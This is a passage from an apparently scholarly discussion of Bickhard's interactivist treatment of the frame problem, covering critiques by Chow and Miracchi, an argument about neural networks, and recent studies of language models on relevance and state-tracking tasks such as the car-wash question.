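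The computational problem is easy to solve if the results don't have to be useful. For example, a thinker could consult only the top three items on a grocery list, whatever the task. The search would be quick, but it would help only with shopping. Heuristics, or quick rules of thumb, do better because they can limit a search and still bring up helpful information. But Chow objects to philosophers who treat them as a complete solution. By themselves, heuristics can explain why a search ends, but not why it tends to turn up the right things.

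The same objection applies to dynamic presuppositions. An agent that presupposes there is no paint shower saves time by not thinking about one, but Bickhard still has to explain why the things it does think about are usually the ones that matter.

One of Chow's examples shows the difficulty. The result of a football game can bear on whether there is beer in a friend's fridge, though the two seem unrelated, if the friend's favorite team was playing and he drinks too much whenever it wins. In Bickhard's terms, a visitor has an indication that opening the fridge would lead to having a beer. The visitor should drop this indication on hearing that the team won. The indication presupposes that there is beer, so it is false if there is none, but this doesn't help the visitor realize that it is false before opening the door.

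Bickhard can answer that indications depend on context. Hearing the score can change what the sight of the fridge indicates to the visitor, so the visitor doesn't have to search through any beliefs.

This works for connections the agent has already built, but it can have built only a few of the possible ones. If 30 background outcomes can each take two values, they make more than a billion contexts (2³⁰). An agent can't store separate indications for each context, so each connection has to depend on just a few background outcomes. Choosing those few is again a problem of relevance.

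Bickhard would say that the agent finds out by trial and error. He and Terveen admit in their book that implicit definition doesn't make anyone omniscient. A visitor who keeps finding the fridge empty after wins may eventually make the connection. But someone who learns of the friend's habits at lunch can work out that evening that the beer has probably gone, without first making a mistake to learn from. The agent could construct this indication, but also countless others, and Bickhard doesn't explain what leads it to this one.

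Chow argues that nobody fully solves the epistemological problem. The way objects fall on Earth was relevant to the motions of the planets long before Newton discovered the connection, and many other relevant facts must still be unknown. In everyday life, people make do with judgments that are good enough. If Chow is right, the need to learn from failure is not a defect in Bickhard's theory, because every thinker has to learn this way.

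According to Chow, people do solve the representational problem. He imagines someone looking for *The Hound of the Baskervilles* in a large bookcase. The search is short if the books are ordered by author, but if they are in random order, no search method will work well except by luck. A heuristic likewise succeeds only if the agent's knowledge is already suitably ordered.

Chow points out that this problem doesn't depend on storing knowledge as sentences, so it also arises for a web of indications. Interactivism has the beginnings of a solution, because the web connects each outcome to what the agent can do next. But encodings can also be well organized, for example in the network of mental files with many connections that Chow suggests. The need for organization therefore doesn't refute interactivism, but it gives no reason to prefer interactivism to well-organized encodings.

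### Other diagnoses

*Updating the Frame Problem for AI Research* (Miracchi 2020) gives interactivists more support. Miracchi argues that relevance is a relation between an agent and the world, while a computation depends only on the formal properties of what it processes. Her example is the rule that you bring something when a colleague invites you to dinner. The invitation may come by email or in conversation, in many wordings, and the gift may be wine, flowers or a toy for the colleague's child. In another context, the words of the invitation might be a request for advice on how to invite someone else, and a guest who arrives with a bottle of wine may be planning to keep it. Miracchi concludes that formal procedures can only imitate such behavior, and only under tightly controlled conditions.

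Unlike Bickhard, she keeps an important role for computational representations. She thinks they help produce intelligent behavior when combined in the right way with a body and an environment. She and her colleagues studied six examples from research on legged robots that use opportunities for action in their surroundings. In two of the examples, the robots explicitly represent these opportunities at the most abstract level, but this works only because they exploit simpler opportunities without representing them. This resembles Bickhard's concession that the links between interactions are explicit while the conditions behind them are implicit.

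Miracchi is right that the wording of an invitation doesn't determine what it means, but a formal procedure with enough information about the context might still respond correctly. In 2020 she could cite the brittleness of existing AI as evidence against this, but language models now recognize invitations in almost any wording.

In 2024, Johannes Jaeger and colleagues made the stronger claim that finding what is relevant can't itself be computation. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, they argued, and a living thing first has to turn its messy situation into one. This would also be awkward for Bickhard, who compares indications to pointers, the items in a computer program that direct it to other items. He adds that the comparison may fail if indications vary continuously, but a web of separate indications could run on a computer, and by Jaeger's argument such a web couldn't find what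 is relevant on its own.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus blamed the frame problem on the attempt to build a meaningful situation out of meaningless facts. In his view, skilled people respond directly to what a situation calls for, usually without representing it. Nancy Salay replied that his argument only counts against representations detached from the body and its surroundings, and that embodied representations remain possible. Bickhard's position is close to hers, since he also wants to reform the theory of representation rather than abandon it.

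The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad sees the frame problem as a symptom of ungrounded symbols, which mean something to the programmer but nothing to the machine. This is close to Bickhard's complaint that encodings borrow their content. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to the world through the ability to sort and identify things, which he thought neural networks might learn. Bickhard thinks this would only produce more correspondences.

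### Bickhard's argument about neural networks

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. In the networks Bickhard discusses, the units respond to a pattern of inputs by settling into a pattern of outputs. Many inputs can produce the same output, so the network sorts them into classes. It can also classify inputs it has never received. Like the two-state machine, the network is finite but covers an unbounded class, which might seem to be what the frame problem requires.

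Bickhard replies by comparing the network to a transducer, a component that converts an input such as a pattern of light into a symbol for a classical AI program. Unboundedly many patterns of light may produce the same symbol, yet this doesn't solve the program's frame problem. The network differs only in that people train it instead of designing it by hand, and the trainer still sets the standard for correct classification. Spreading a representation over many units doesn't help either, because the pattern across those units still represents by correspondence. The network can recognize unboundedly many instances of its categories, but its basic categories are finite in number and explicit.

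He adds that the categories have no content for the network itself. It can't detect that it has misclassified something, because it could check its output only against that same output. He allows that networks could be useful parts of an interactive agent, where they would sort environments so that the agent could set up the right indications.

The point about finite categories matters little in practice, because a network with 1,000 on-off units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, a number with 302 digits. Bickhard is more convincing when he says that a fixed set of categories may fit the world badly, but a finite brain faces the same risk. His point about content is separate from the frame problem, which is about whether a network can store and process what it needs to act appropriately. It might be able to do that even if its categories mean nothing to it.

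The networks in Bickhard's paper classify an input and stop. Developers now use language models, which are networks trained to predict text, as agents that can run a command on a computer, read the result and try something else. Bickhard's paper discusses only the earlier networks, so extending his argument to these agents is an inference. By his criteria, an agent that runs a command to create a file and then notices that the file is missing seems to have detected an error. An interactivist could object that the agent has no goals of its own, or that it has only compared one piece of text with another. Both objections concern whether the agent really represents anything, and neither implies that it can't tell what is relevant.

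### Language models on frame-problem tasks

Several recent studies have given language models tasks based on the frame problem. Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked models to act as a city guide. The models received ten facts about the city, including that an apartment building might collapse and that mimosas were blooming in a park. They had to decide which facts affected the route to the library, then revise the route after the path near a café closed and the traveler asked to go on to a museum.

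Oka ran 13 model versions five times each and scored the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0, while small open models averaged between 0 and 28. The only grader was GPT-4o, itself one of the tested models. The task also avoids much of the wide problem by listing ten candidates for relevance, whereas a real guide would have to pick out the building and ignore the flowers without a list.

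Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested models on a task closer to the original problem of tracking what actions change. The models read a description of a small world, such as one with trucks, crates and pallets, and a list of up to 19 actions, then answered questions about the result. They sometimes changed the state of an object that an action hadn't affected, or failed to update one that it had. They also missed indirect effects, for instance that lifting one block off another leaves the lower block clear.

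Wu and Liu then had the models write out the state of every object after each action. On one measure of state tracking in the world of trucks and crates, GPT-4o's score rose from 74% to 95%. In another world, where the starting description listed every connection between locations, its score fell from 80% to 53%. Wu and Liu suspect that the length of this list caused the drop. Writing out the state helped in one small world and may have hurt in another where there was more to write, as Bickhard would expect. But the method also gave the models a handwritten description of what each action requires and does, so the improvement can't all be attributed to writing out the state.

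A simpler question that has attracted more attention is whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 this question 20 times under each of several conditions. With no further instructions, it never recommended driving. When Jo assigned it an expert role and added facts such as the car being parked in the driveway, it gave the right answer 30% of the time. With the same role but an instruction to set out the situation and the task before answering, it was right 85% of the time.

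The model described the task as being about the car in all 17 correct answers from the latter condition, and as being about the person in the three wrong ones. It had the necessary knowledge but often failed to use it, which matches Chow's distinction between having information and accessing it when it is relevant. Jo tested only one model on one question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study, found that the same technique gave 100% correct answers in a 10-line prompt but only 0–30% in a 60-line one.

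Explicit encodings can also answer the question. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) gives axioms stating that only a car wash can wash the car and that the car must be in the same place as whatever washes it. A program that reasons backward from the goal finds that the car is with its owner, not at the car wash, so any plan must include moving it. But whoever wrote these axioms already knew what mattered. Chow likewise argues that AI programs' heuristics work because programmers have already decided what is relevant to the task.

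In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 questions of this kind. Each asks for help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes, and includes numbers that invite a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along with the plan on 54.8% of the questions. Eight of the 12 models did so on fewer than 30%. The researchers selected questions that made a strong model fail, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

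Some models noticed the problem and helped with the plan anyway. When the researchers removed the misleading task and asked about the underlying fact, the models could often supply it. Simple changes to the instructions also removed much of the difficulty. As in Jo's experiment, the main trouble was applying knowledge the models already had.

### What the results mean for the argument

One way to reconcile the models' successes with Bickhard's theory is to say that networks do carry implicit content. Bickhard would then be wrong about networks, though still right that coping with the world requires such content. This is most plausible for agents that act and respond to the consequences, such as those that run commands and read the results. It is less plausible for a model answering a single question about a car wash, since the model can't interact with the car. Success at a task doesn't by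 itself establish that a network's content is implicit in Bickhard's sense, because a system of encodings might have learned to do the same things.

Another possibility is that networks do consist of encodings, as Bickhard says, and that a system of encodings can take account of what matters. This would undermine his reductio, which requires that no such system could. The models' failures give his argument only limited support, because a system that sometimes overlooks a relevant fact has not run out of memory or computing time, and people overlook relevant facts too.

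Bickhard's best defense is probably that people supply the content. Language models learn from text by writers who already knew what was relevant, and Oka's list and Wu and Liu's descriptions of actions provided further help. This fits his remark that networks learn to meet a trainer's standard. But the defense relies on his other argument, that encodings only borrow their content. A network could borrow all its content from people and still find the relevant parts, in which case the frame problem would not be what is wrong with encodings.
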